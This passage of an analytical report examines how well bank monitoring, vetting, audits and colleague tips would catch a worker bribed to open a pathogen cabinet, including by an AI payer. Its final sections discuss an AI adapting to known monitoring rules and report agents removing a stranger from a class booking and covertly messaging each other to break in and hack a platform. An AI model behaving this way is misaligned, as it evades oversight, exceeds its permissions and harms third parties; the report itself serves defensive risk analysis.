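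Most of the spies in Fischer's data were volunteers, who usually contacted a foreign government themselves. Almost 40% of the volunteers were caught in the act, compared with only 7% of recruited spies. One likely reason is that American counterintelligence watches the buyers. Randy Jeffries, a messenger who took classified papers from his employer in 1985, visited a Soviet military office in Washington. The FBI noticed his visits and caught him by posing as his Soviet contacts, without needing a bank record. The technician's payer approached her, so she never has to enter a building that the FBI is watching, and the high rate of early arrests among volunteers is weak evidence about her chances of being caught.

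### Whether spies still work for money

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US Defense Department research group, keeps a separate database. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, uses it to compare 209 people by when they began spying. Several coders entered the data from open sources using a detailed codebook. The database includes some people who were never convicted, such as those who defected, died before trial or received immunity, if there was clear evidence against them.

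Of the 67 people who began in 1990 or later, 68% received no payment. Money was a motive for 28%, down from 41% of those who began before 1980 and 45% of those who began in the 1980s. It was still the most common motive, followed by divided loyalties at 22%.

The unpaid share may have risen because the later group includes more people who leaked secrets to the public, broke export laws or acted as unregistered foreign agents, rather than because foreign governments had become less willing to pay. Classic espionage, in which someone passes controlled national security information to a foreign government, fell from 95% of cases in the 1980s to 78% in the later group. Someone who gives documents to a newspaper doesn't usually expect a fee, so adding leakers would raise the unpaid share even if classic spies were paid as much as before.

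Motives are also hard to count. By Fischer's figures, money was a motive for about two-thirds of the spies up to 1998, well above Herbig's percentages for the same decades. The two databases overlap heavily, so the gap probably comes from how the coders defined and counted motives. Both figures are therefore uncertain guides to how many insiders would take a bribe.

An earlier PERSEREC report, from 2008, found that apparently no American spy had been paid since 2000. The 68% figure in the 2017 update doesn't show whether this was right, because it combines the 1990s with later years. But at least one person in the update was still trying to sell secrets. Brian Orr, a civilian engineer who lost his access to Air Force satellite networks in 2011, sold two thumb drives of data for $5,000 to an FBI agent who he thought was a Chinese representative. Zhao and Schultz later took money from real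 foreign contacts, so even if the finding was correct in 2008, an employer could not rely on it now.

### The spies who are missing from the data

The authorities eventually identified every spy in these collections. Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly other cases that remain unpublicized or undiscovered. We therefore can't work out the sensitivity of financial monitoring from the known cases alone. If 100 workers took bribes and the authorities caught 20 of them, ten through their finances, financial monitoring would account for half of the known cases but would have caught only 10% of the bribed workers.

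The missing cases can also create false trends. Herbig calls it heartening that 37% of the spies who began before 1980 lasted five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began since 1990. But her data end in 2015, so a spy who started in 2012 could not yet have lasted five years, and one who started in 2005 might still have been spying undetected.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose that half of all spies last two years before someone catches them and half last 12, and that equal numbers start every year. By 2015 the authorities would have caught 92% of the short-lived spies who started after 1990, but only 52% of the long-lived ones. The long-lived spies would make up about 36% of the known cases, although they were half of the real total:

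0.52 / (0.52 + 0.92) ≈ 0.36

Almost everyone who started before 1980 would have been caught by then, so the known share of long-lived spies would appear to drop from 50% to 36% even if detection had not improved. Detection may well have improved since the Cold War, but the drop in Herbig's figures is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because her database keeps gaining old cases. Some of the 36 people added after the 2008 report had begun spying much earlier and came to light only later.

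Published accounts may also leave out how a case started. The Senate committee had to tell Ames's story without revealing classified information, and Herbig notes that open sources are often deliberately vague about counterintelligence. Prosecutors sometimes accept a guilty plea to a lesser charge partly to keep their methods out of court. A bank report could therefore have been the first lead in a case that the public record attributes to something else or leaves unexplained. If this happens often, the known cases understate how well financial monitoring works, but nobody outside government can tell how often it happens.

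### Insiders who do it for other reasons

Some insiders never wanted payment, so there is none to find. Hassan Abujihaad, a US Navy signalman, sent classified plans for the movements of a group of warships to the publishers of a jihadist website because he sympathized with their cause. The investigation that led to him began when police found a computer disk in a London house. After the CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard in 1983, he betrayed several of its operations to the KGB in retaliation. When investigators examined the losses that Ames caused, they spent months working out which ones Howard could have caused instead.

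Pressure and personal ties can also replace money as a motive. In Fischer's data, coercion was a motive for six of the 30 people recruited by foreign intelligence services. Among those recruited by family or friends, wanting to please someone was a slightly more common motive than wanting money. Many people had more than one motive, so some of those who were coerced or wanted to please someone also received a payment that could be detected.

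These cases limit how well the employer's monitoring can protect the cabinet, though they do not lower its sensitivity to bribes, which is measured only among people who take them. If a payer expects the employer to watch the technician's accounts and threatens the technician's brother instead of offering her $40,000, she may still open the door, and her bank statements will show nothing unusual.

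## What audits, fraud surveys and border corruption add

The known spies are too few to show how much an employer gains by seeing more records or knowing its workers better. Tax audits and surveys of workplace fraud cover far more people. Border officers who take smugglers' money are rarer, but their position is close to the technician's because a government vets them and then posts them at a physical barrier that other people will pay to get past.

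### Income that somebody else reports

A tax authority normally audits returns that look suspicious, so its results reveal little about evasion that nobody suspected. An employer that investigates only flagged workers has the same problem. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, avoided this problem by studying random audits in Denmark. Auditors thoroughly examined a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers and deliberately left the other half unaudited.

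The researchers separated income by who reports it. Third parties, such as employers, report some income directly to the tax authority, which can compare their figures with the tax return. Other income appears only if the taxpayer declares it. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for income that third parties report and 37% for income that taxpayers report themselves. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was low:

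0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37% ≈ 2.1%

Nearly nine-tenths of that evasion came from the 5% of income that no third party had reported.

The Danish tax authority deals with millions of people and knows hardly any of them personally, yet evasion almost disappears where it can check what they report against figures from third parties. Monitoring can therefore work in a large population. If banks struggle to find criminal money, it may be partly because nobody sends them an independent list of what each customer should have received.

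The experiment randomised who was audited but not how people earned their income. People who want to evade tax may choose to work for themselves, which would widen the gap even if third-party reports had no effect. But the evasion rates differ by a factor of more than 100, and self-employed Danes are unlikely to be that much less honest than everyone else.

American audits show a similar pattern. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) gives a misreporting rate of 1% for income, such as wages, that third parties report and withhold tax from. The rate is 6% when they report the income but don't withhold tax, and 55% when they report little or none of it, as with sole proprietors' earnings. These rates come from returns for 2014 to 2016, and the 2022 projections assume that people's reporting has not changed since. The IRS has delayed its next update (Bell, 2026, *IRS delays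 release of latest Tax Gap amount*).

Misreporting also includes honest mistakes, which are hard to separate from fraud. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates the deliberate part, including undetected fraud, at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds* reports that this is about 2–6% of the tax owed, and that the head of the IRS objected that GAO's definition of fraud was too broad. The technician's employer would face the same difficulty with unexplained money such as the $22,000 in the earlier example.

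### Why a bribe is harder to see than a salary

A company that reports what it pays its staff usually has no reason to hide the payments. The technician's payer wants secrecy as much as she does, so neither will report the $40,000. The closest equivalent in taxation is probably a householder who pays a builder in cash for a discount. Such income belongs in the group with 55% misreporting, and even that rate may be too low for a bribe. The IRS warns that its projections don't fully represent illegal activities, foreign activities or digital assets, because it lacks the data, and a bribe could involve all three.

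These rates measure how much income people misreport, not how often the authorities catch them, so none of them is a sensitivity. Many people probably report their wages correctly because they know the tax authority already has the figure, so there is nothing to detect. Good records might likewise deter the technician from accepting a bank transfer, but she could then ask for cash, and the employer would be no better off.

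Auditors miss some hidden income too. The IRS adjusts for this with detection controlled estimation, a statistical technique that estimates how much unreported income auditors missed. The IRS publishes no standard errors for the adjusted rates, so readers can't tell how precise they are.

An employer could look for similar gaps by comparing its own investigators. Suppose one finds undisclosed loans in 90 of 1,000 randomly assigned files, and another finds them in 60 of another 1,000. The second has probably missed about a third of the loans, and more if the first also missed some. This would work for loans because they are common. If one worker in 1,000 were bribed, differences between the investigators' totals would be due far more to chance than to skill.

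Third-party records could still help the employer by accounting for innocent money. In the earlier comparison of income with spending and savings, if a couple volunteered records that settled the husband's income exactly, the typical error would fall from about $8,800 to about $7,800:

√(6,000² + 5,000²) ≈ 7,800

The employer could then investigate any gap above $16,000 rather than $18,000 and still keep its false-positive rate at 2%. Its chance of catching a $20,000 bribe would rise from 59% to 69%, and its chance of catching a $10,000 one from 18% to 22%. The gain is modest for a considerable intrusion into the couple's affairs, and it would disappear if the husband took cash for his weekend jobs and left it off his tax return.

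### Who first notices workplace fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about cases they have personally investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In each case, someone had used their job to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Of these cases, 45% involved corruption, which includes bribery and kickbacks.

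Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal audits came next with 15%, followed by management reviews with 13%. Automated monitoring of transactions or data first exposed at most 5%.

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they first exposed about 24% of all the frauds, roughly five times as many as automated monitoring did. Banks and other financial institutions supplied 3% of the tips and first exposed about 1% of the frauds. But police first alerted employers to a few of the frauds, and some of those cases may have started with a suspicious activity report (SAR).

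The low figure for automated monitoring doesn't prove that it works badly, because a fraud counts towards that figure only if the organisation had monitoring installed and it detected the fraud before anyone else did. The frauds it found had typically lasted about seven months, compared with 12 months for those found through tips. Monitoring may be faster, or it may mainly catch simple frauds that would have come out soon anyway.

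Across all methods, the median fraud lasted 12 months. One-third were discovered within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. Frauds by ordinary employees, as opposed to managers or owners, lasted a median of eight months, perhaps because junior staff have less power to conceal them.

Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud, compared with 17 months at those without one. The survey can't show that hotlines caused the difference, since organisations that set one up may also be better run in other ways. But a hotline is cheap, so the technician's employer would risk little by trying one.

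### What an expensive car tells an employer

The examiners judged that 39% of the fraudsters had been living beyond their means, the most common of the 20 warning signs ACFE asked about. They judged that 29% had financial difficulties, and some fraudsters showed both signs.

These percentages would be more useful alongside figures for innocent workers, which the survey doesn't collect. Suppose 39% of bribed workers visibly live beyond their means, and so do 5% of innocent ones because they have wealthy parents or large debts. In a workforce of 5,000 with five bribed workers, the employer would notice about two bribed workers and 250 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its suspicions would be right.

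An unexplained new lifestyle is more useful as a second piece of evidence. It multiplies the odds of guilt by 39/5, or about eight. If the employer's software had already flagged a worker, and the flag had a 3% chance of being correct, the new lifestyle would raise the probability of guilt to about 19%. This assumes that the two signs are independent, which they would not be if the software had flagged the payment for her new car.

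Hindsight may also have inflated the 39%. An examiner who knows that an employee stole $100,000 is more likely to remember that employee's holidays as extravagant than an honest colleague's similar ones. The survey found that 16% of the fraudsters had shown none of the warning signs.

### The frauds that nobody submitted

The ACFE survey includes only discovered frauds that examiners chose to report, and ACFE acknowledges that its data don't represent all occupational fraud. The results may exaggerate the importance of tips if employers tend to hire a certified examiner after an accusation but handle a blocked payment themselves. The results could also understate how long the wrongdoing lasts, as with the known spies.

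Most of these cases also left evidence that a bribe would not, because 90% involved asset misappropriation, the theft or misuse of an employer's resources. Comparing the accounts with what the organisation owns can reveal a false invoice or a missing laptop. The technician takes nothing from her employer, so its books will still balance. Internal audits and account reconciliation are therefore much less useful, unless the auditors also examine the records of who opened the cabinet.

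An unusually close relationship may be a better clue to bribery. The examiners noted one with a vendor or customer in 29% of corruption cases, compared with 17% of all cases. A colleague could notice a purchasing manager having lunch with the same supplier every week without knowing about any payment. But the technician has no supplier to favour, and she may never meet her payer in front of colleagues.

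### Bribed officers at the border

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers inspect people and vehicles at border crossings, and its agents patrol between the crossings. Smugglers can gain a great deal by bribing a single officer or agent. Government Executive's *Corruption persists at Customs and Border Protection* (2013) mentions an officer in El Paso, Texas, who was arrested in 2007 for conspiring to import 5,000 pounds of marijuana a month.

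GAO's *Border Security* (2012) counts 144 current or former CBP employees arrested or indicted for corruption between fiscal years 2005 and 2012. By October 2012, 125 of them had been convicted. The count includes corruption other than bribery. In June 2011, when the total stood at 127, the commissioner of CBP told the Senate that 95 of those cases had compromised the agency's mission. *13 CBP employees arrested for corruption this administration*, by the watchdog group POGO, later listed 207 officers and agents arrested since 2004.

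GAO's total averages 18 people a year in a workforce that grew from about 44,000 to 61,000, or roughly one employee in 3,000 each year. The share who were corrupt at any given time must have been higher, because most would have been corrupt for a while before their arrest. If that period averaged three years, about 54 were active at once, or 0.1% of the workforce. This estimate happens to match the base rate in the invented example of 5,000 workers, but it leaves out everyone who was never caught. If the authorities caught only half, the real share would be at least 0.2%.

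Officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that drug traffickers were trying both to bribe serving officers and to get their own people hired. Most of the 144 worked along the southwest border, but so did 57% of all officers and agents in fiscal 2011, so most would have worked there even if smugglers had chosen officers at random. The share would have to be much larger than 57% to prove that smugglers targeted the area, as they would if bribery concentrates where payers need help.

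### What vetting found

Applicants for these jobs had to disclose their finances, undergo a background investigation, and take drug and polygraph tests. Once hired, they faced random drug tests and periodic reinvestigations. CBP allocated about $166 million to its integrity programmes in fiscal 2012, about $2,700 per employee.

Some of this screening clearly worked. Federal News Network's *DHS underscores efforts to battle corruption* describes an applicant who had accepted $1,000 to let people store vehicles loaded with marijuana at his home, and whom CBP turned down. CBP had given polygraph tests to about 10,000 applicants since 2008, and its examiners also interviewed people and recorded what they admitted. An admission is useful even if the polygraph detects lies poorly, because investigators can check it.

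GAO found that CBP did not track whether the polygraph, the background investigation or something else had supplied the information that ruled an applicant out, so how much each kind of screening contributed is unknown. GAO reported in 2024 that polygraph pass rates had generally improved after CBP changed the examination, including its restrictions on past marijuana use. The higher pass rates may just mean that CBP rejects fewer people for conduct it now accepts.

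Screening before hiring can't find corruption that begins later. According to Federal News Network, a CBP leader told Congress that some agents became corrupt about nine years into their careers. Drug Policy Facts' *Infiltration of Customs and Border Protection Agency* quotes GAO as saying that financial trouble after hiring may have made some employees vulnerable to bribes, and that some of those arrested had no disciplinary record. In ACFE's fraud survey, 88% of the fraudsters had never faced a fraud charge and 85% had no known fraud-related discipline at work. Most honest workers also have clean records, so a clean record does little to distinguish them from fraudsters.

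Continuous checks are meant to fill this gap, but CBP's experience can't show how well they work. In 2012 the agency was still considering polygraph tests for serving officers and had not worked out what they would cost.

### How the border cases came to light

CBP employees and members of the public can report suspected corruption, anonymously if they wish, to a joint intake centre that passes allegations to investigators. Other law enforcement agencies also receive allegations. There appears to be no public count of how many of the 144 cases began with a colleague, an informant, a seized shipment or an unusual bank deposit.

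CBP should have been able to supply part of the answer, because its components were supposed to study corruption cases to identify the weaknesses that had made them possible. The Bangor Daily News article *Customs and Border Protection corruption is rare but serious when it happens* (2013) quotes GAO's finding that the agency had not completed some of these studies for employees convicted since October 2004. CBP agreed to finish them.

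Border corruption may also be easier to discover than a single bribe, because smugglers usually need help more than once. Suppose each shipment has a 2% chance of exposing the officer, perhaps because another checkpoint finds the drugs and the driver talks. After 50 shipments, the chance that at least one has exposed him is about 64%:

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The technician opens the cabinet once, so her chance of being caught would stay at 2%. A smuggling operation also has drivers, buyers and rivals who can trade information for a lighter sentence, while she and her payer may be the only people who know about their deal. Border arrests are therefore a poor guide to how often an employer would catch her, even though the jobs look alike.

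### Records, vetting and colleagues

In the tax studies, detection depended mostly on records supplied by honest third parties. Records helped much less in detecting workplace fraud, where fraudsters commonly forged or altered documents and tips exposed more cases than any other method. The evidence for vetting is weaker. CBP's checks kept out at least some unsuitable applicants, but nobody has measured how well they predict who will take a bribe nine years later.

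So an employer's knowledge of its workers probably matters most when it comes from the people who see them every day. A file compiled before the technician was hired can't show that she has just asked a colleague to swap night shifts, or that she left the room at an odd moment. A colleague who reports the open cabinet could also expose a bribe without seeing any money, even if the technician keeps it in cash or the payer has only promised it for later. Bank screening has no equivalent, apart from the occasional employee who knows a customer.

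The earlier illustration assumed that colleagues and financial disclosures had a 20% chance of revealing each bribed worker. The fraud survey can't confirm that figure, but it makes it more plausible that an employer relying on bank reports alone would miss many bribes that its own staff could have reported.

The main weakness of relying on colleagues is delay. If frauds came to light at a constant rate, with a median time to detection of 12 months, only about 1.3% would surface in the first week. But a colleague who had turned down the same offer could report the offer before anyone opened the cabinet.

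## When the payer is an AI that can study the rules

A payer who expects such a report will choose carefully whom to ask, and an AI could also plan the payment around the monitoring rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces game theorists' work on such contests to arms control in the 1960s and lists later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring. The mathematics shows which kinds of monitoring lose the most effectiveness when the other side adapts.

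### How a known rule loses accuracy

Children with many books at home tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to decide whom to admit. If parents learned of the rule, they could fill the house with unread books, and the number would predict much less. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game with two players. The first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. The second sees the rule and can change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person who would be rejected gains 2 by being accepted, and changes their features whenever doing so costs less than 2.

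A rule that worked well on old data can do badly once people know it, because everyone who was just short of the threshold moves across it.

The earlier comparison of income with spending and savings shows how much this could weaken screening by the technician's employer. The comparison flagged any unexplained gap above $18,000, which caught a $20,000 bribe 59% of the time and flagged 2% of innocent workers. Suppose a payer who knows the threshold can hide half the money from the employer. The visible part of the bribe is then $10,000, and the chance of a flag falls to 18%. The employer could restore the 59% detection rate by lowering its threshold to $8,000, but it would then flag about 18% of innocent workers. In a workforce of 5,000, that is 900 people instead of 100.

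Hardt and colleagues propose a shift of this kind. Their algorithm works out how far people would move to be accepted and makes the threshold stricter by that amount. When the cost function for moving has a fairly simple structure, the resulting rule is close to the best possible one. In their game, a stricter threshold need not exclude people who deserve acceptance, because they can move too. But an honest worker who inherits money doesn't know to make her gap look smaller, so the stricter threshold flags her.

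When the difficulty of changing behavior follows a more complicated pattern, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that is only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. These results describe the worst case. An employer with a handful of rules can try the alternatives. Its bigger problem is probably that it doesn't know what is easy or hard for the payer to change.

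Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily change a review's word count but would lose money by removing a link, since the link is often the point of the spam. They then simulated spammers who changed their reviews to get past the filter. Even small changes were enough for the new method to beat a standard classifier, including when the researchers had misjudged the spammers' costs.

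For bribery, the equivalent of the link is that the worker has to end up better off, or at least believe that she will. A payer can change the size or timing of a payment more easily than it can change this requirement. Monitoring a worker's overall finances should therefore be harder to evade than a rule about single transactions, although it would still miss money that the payer has only promised.

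The spam experiment can't show how far a bank's detection rate would fall against an AI, because different things are easy to change in a review and in a payment. It does suggest that a monitor should test its rules against an opponent who responds to them, as well as against old cases.

### Checks that the payer cannot predict

Hardt and colleagues say that keeping the rules secret is "not a robust solution", since the rules may leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. They accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) also want an audit that works when the other side knows the procedure. The auditor in their model announces how likely each check is, and chance decides which checks take place.

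Their example is a hospital that wants to stop employees from looking at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital can't inspect every access, so it sets a probability p of auditing each possible target and a punishment x for anyone it catches. An employee who violates a particular target can expect:

p × (payoff if audited − x) + (1 − p) × (payoff if not audited)

The employee picks the target with the highest value, so the hospital does best by spreading its audits so that no target stands out.

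Suppose the laboratory has two cabinets and can check the staff of only one of them each month. A payer would gain $60,000 from opening the first cabinet or $20,000 from opening the second, and would lose $40,000 if the employer caught the attempt. If the employer divides its checks evenly, the payer can expect to make $10,000 from the first cabinet:

0.5 × $60,000 − 0.5 × $40,000 = $10,000

If the employer instead checks the first cabinet's staff 62.5% of the time and the second's 37.5%, the payer can expect to lose $2,500 at either cabinet. Knowing the percentages doesn't help the payer unless it can also find out which group the employer will check this month. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only some targets, such as managers who review only their own staff.

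Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds and an auditor that checks some of them. One version of the company knew which rounds the auditor would check. It reported the true figure in those rounds and inflated it by five percentage points in all the others, and the audits found no discrepancies. One of the simulated auditors would have started checking every round after a suspicious result, but it never got one. When the auditor drew a random schedule and kept it private, the audits did find discrepancies.

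The simulation used invented data, so its results are not evidence about real companies or banks. But the odds under a secret schedule can be calculated without that data. If an auditor secretly picks four of the 12 rounds at random and the company cheats in eight, the audits have a 1 in 495 chance of missing all the cheating. If the company cheats in only one round, the chance of missing it is two in three. A secret schedule is therefore much better at catching a long series of payments than a single payment, which may be all the technician's payer needs.

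Secrecy also matters after a check has taken place. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits and an opponent who can count them. In the simplest case there are two nights and one inspection. An opponent who breaks the rules gains 1 if unnoticed and loses 1 if the inspector is there.

If the opponent can see whether the inspection has happened, the inspector's best plan is to inspect on the first night with probability 1/3. Breaking the rules that night is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Waiting is also worth 1/3, because that is the chance that the inspector has used the visit and left the second night free. If the opponent can't see the inspection, the inspector can choose either night with equal probability, and breaking the rules is worth nothing on average.

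In von Stengel's model, an inspector who commits to the right random schedule can keep the opponent honest for as long as any inspections remain. Automated record checks have an advantage because they never run out and the worker doesn't see them. But when reinvestigations happen every five years, the worker knows after each one that the next is a long way off.

Ticket inspectors in Munich had a similar problem. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) discusses the city treasurer's complaint that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. One likely reason was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets.

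### What it takes to deter a worker

An employer would rather prevent the bribe than detect it. Avenhaus gives a condition for this, originally for a country that might break an arms treaty. If p is the chance of detection, breaking the rules has a negative expected value when:

(1 − p) × gain − p × loss < 0

which is the same as:

p > gain / (gain + loss)

A worker who stands to gain $50,000 and lose the equivalent of $1 million in earnings, reputation and freedom should refuse if she thinks the chance of detection is above about 4.8%. For the technician's $40,000, the threshold is about 3.8%.

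Rearranging the formula gives the smallest bribe worth taking at a given chance of detection. The table shows this amount for three detection rates from the earlier illustrations, again with a loss of $1 million.

| Monitoring | Chance of catching the worker | Smallest bribe worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Bank reports, 4% of flags reviewed | 0.5% | About $5,000 |
| Bank reports, every flag reviewed | 12.5% | About $143,000 |
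| Bank reports plus colleagues and disclosures | 30% | About $429,000 |

So monitoring that misses seven bribes in eight could still make the technician turn down $40,000. This is a strong argument against judging a vetting system only by how many bribes it misses. A payer could offer more, but a larger payment would be harder to hide.

Real workers may not do this calculation, and those who do can only guess at the chance of detection. The sailor Wenheng Zhao took $14,866. If he stood to lose the equivalent of $1 million, taking the money made sense only if he thought the chance of detection was below 1.5%. He may have believed that or may not have thought about it much. We hear only about people who took the money, so cases like his can't show how many others refused.

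False alarms weaken deterrence slightly, because they make honesty riskier too. With Avenhaus's adjustment, the condition becomes:

p > (gain + false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm) / (gain + loss)

If a false alarm costs an innocent worker $100,000 in lost promotions, a 2% false-positive rate raises the detection probability needed to deter the $50,000 bribe from 4.8% to 5.0%, and a 16% rate raises it to 6.3%. This loss of deterrence is small, so the harm to innocent people is a better reason to avoid false alarms.

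The employer could punish people more severely instead of catching more of them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to Hardt and colleagues' game and find that only the product of the detection rate and the stakes affects behaviour. In their example, a loan applicant with 2 at stake can fake a statement of assets for 0.2 or earn a real credential for 0.6. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, faking costs an average of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant cheats. If it detects 40%, faking costs an average of 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

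Doubling the punishment would deter applicants as much as doubling the detection rate, but it would also hurt anyone the lender wrongly accused. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear this harm will prefer harsh penalties and few checks, while society would be better off with the reverse. They also find that auditing more than is needed to deter cheating isn't worthwhile. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) concludes that higher penalties can only help, but in its model an audit never accuses an honest person. An employer with 100 false flags a year is closer to Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model.

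Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also say that some cheating can remain under the best policy, because deterring the last few people costs too much. An employer that guards a dangerous pathogen may not be able to tolerate even one open cabinet, whereas a lender can tolerate a few false statements, so the employer should be willing to spend more on deterrence than is usually optimal in their model.

### What it takes to deter an AI

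The same formula gives a very different answer for the payer. Suppose an AI would gain the equivalent of $1 million from the open cabinet and would lose only the $50,000 it had paid. The employer would have to catch more than 95% of such attempts to deter it:

1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 50,000) ≈ 0.95

If the AI had nothing to lose, nothing short of certain detection would be enough.

The law can't easily deter an AI with harsher penalties. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* describes a paper by Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp, who argues that no workable way exists to punish an AI agent. Someone can copy it or restart it under a new account faster than the authorities can act.

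An AI might still have reasons to avoid exposure. Its developer could withdraw the model, stopping every copy the developer runs, and people would start looking for anything else the AI had planned. An AI with long-term aims might consider that a serious loss, but one that cared only about opening the cabinet would not. An employer can't tell in advance which kind of AI it faces, so it shouldn't rely on deterring the payer.

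Monitoring therefore has to work mainly through the person who receives the money. The technician can lose her career and her freedom, even if the AI has little to lose, and the AI can't open the cabinet without her or a colleague. But the AI could tell her that nobody will ever find out, and she would have no good way to check. To deter her, her employer has to persuade her that its monitoring works. It can do that by describing in general terms what it checks, without revealing when.

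### Approaching several workers

A payer whose first offer fails may have to try someone else, and each refusal creates a person who could report it. If each worker who receives an offer reports it with probability 20%, independently of the others, the chance that ten offers produce at least one report is:

1 − (1 − 0.20)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A single report of an offer can be more useful to the employer than a suspicious deposit. The employer learns from it that somebody wants the cabinet opened, and can then guard the cabinet without knowing who else has received an offer.

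The 89% assumes that the payer makes all ten offers. In practice a payer would stop as soon as someone accepted. Suppose each worker has a 20% chance of reporting the offer, a 10% chance of accepting it and a 70% chance of quietly refusing. The payer then has about a one in three chance of finding a willing worker before anyone reports:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20) ≈ 0.33

This is better for the employer than most of the detection rates in the earlier illustrations, but it depends on the payer choosing workers more or less at random. If a payer selected people well enough that 30% accepted and only 5% reported, its chance of success before any report would rise to about 86%. An AI that could study a lot of personal information might be good at this. There seems to be no direct evidence of how good, and a vetted workforce should contain fewer people who would accept.

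Offers that don't look like bribes would also produce fewer reports. If a disguised offer cut the reporting rate from 20% to 5%, ten offers would lead to at least one report only 40% of the time. However, the worker would have to agree to a request without understanding it. Workers may easily do that for a small favour, but they may be hard to persuade if the request is an unexplained visit to a locked cabinet at night.

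Workers may not act independently either. Suppose half of all laboratories have a good relationship with their staff, who report 40% of offers, while staff at the other half report none. The average is still 20%, but ten offers at a randomly chosen laboratory would produce a report only about 50% of the time. Where staff report none, more offers would not raise the chance of a report. An employer should therefore care whether its own staff would report an offer, whatever the average is.

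The employer could find out with a seeded test, in which somebody makes harmless fake offers. The FBI did something similar when it posed as a foreign buyer to catch would-be spies. Fake offers would also make real ones less attractive. If workers believed that one offer in five was a test, accepting would carry at least a 20% chance of getting caught, and the smallest bribe worth taking would rise to $250,000. But staff may resent an employer that tries to trick them, and may then report less. Telling everyone about the programme in advance and never punishing a worker for hesitating might avoid some of that resentment.

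### What AI agents do now

The clearest evidence of AI agents hiring people comes from Mehta and Deshkumar, who collected all 303 tasks publicly listed on the marketplace RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. Requesters had posted 99 of these through channels meant for software. Of those, 52 came through an API key, which lets a program use the site, and 47 came through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

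This doesn't prove that AI agents posted 99 tasks by themselves, because a person can use an API key or tell an AI what to post. The busiest account on the Model Context Protocol posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation but not necessarily an AI with its own plan. Workers couldn't tell whom they were dealing with either, because the site's records labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings.

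Most of the tasks seem harmless. The researchers identified six kinds of abuse, including mass creation of online accounts, impersonation in job interviews, and gathering information about places or people. Their counts of abusive listings are inconsistent, with 35 across the six categories but 51 in the section on screening. One request, from an account that connected through the protocol, was for a person to deliver a particular item to somebody in Barcelona at an exact time, a physical errand an AI can't run itself.

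The listings also show offers rather than completed, paid work. The median price was $25 per worker, and requesters had filled only 0.8% of the places they advertised. When one of the researchers completed a small task and submitted proof, the requester neither accepted the application nor paid. Some workers on the site may therefore do what an agent wants without receiving a payment that a bank could detect.

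An agent on this site can find a stranger, give instructions and promise payment without meeting anyone. But a $25 offer to the public is weak evidence about a $40,000 offer to a vetted worker, because these requesters mostly wanted anyone who would do a small job, while the technician's payer needs one of 50 particular people to risk prison.

There is better evidence that agents look for ways around obstacles. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's place, and removed a stranger from the class. In a more serious case, OpenAI's agents used the company's testing system to leave one another messages about ways to break in. Staff accidentally wiped the messages, but within two days the agents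 had found another way to communicate. They later hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Neither case involved a payment to a worker, and there appears to be no public case of an AI bribing someone with a security clearance. But the incidents make it more plausible that an agent would change its plan after a failed first attempt, which should worry an employer that monitors only one route.

### Adaptation on both sides

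Criminals adapted to bank monitoring long before AI, as Ames did when he split up his cash deposits. The share of launderers that banks catch today already reflects the presence of people who know the rules. Subtracting a further large amount for an AI's ability to adapt would wrongly treat that share as the catch rate against naive criminals.

But banks' detection rate is an average across careless and careful launderers, and an AI might resemble the most careful ones. Suppose half of all launderers are careless and banks catch 20% of them, while the other half are careful and banks catch 2%. The overall rate is 11%. If every launderer became as careful as the second group, the rate would fall to 2%, even without any new methods. How much worse banks would do against an AI depends partly on how many human launderers are already careful, which nobody knows.

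The payer also has less information than the technician's employer. Banks must not tell customers that they have filed a report, so a payer may never learn which payment raised suspicion. An AI could study public manuals and simulate thousands of payments, but the simulations would be only as good as its guesses about the private rules. It couldn't safely practise on the real system, because each failed attempt might lead to an investigation.

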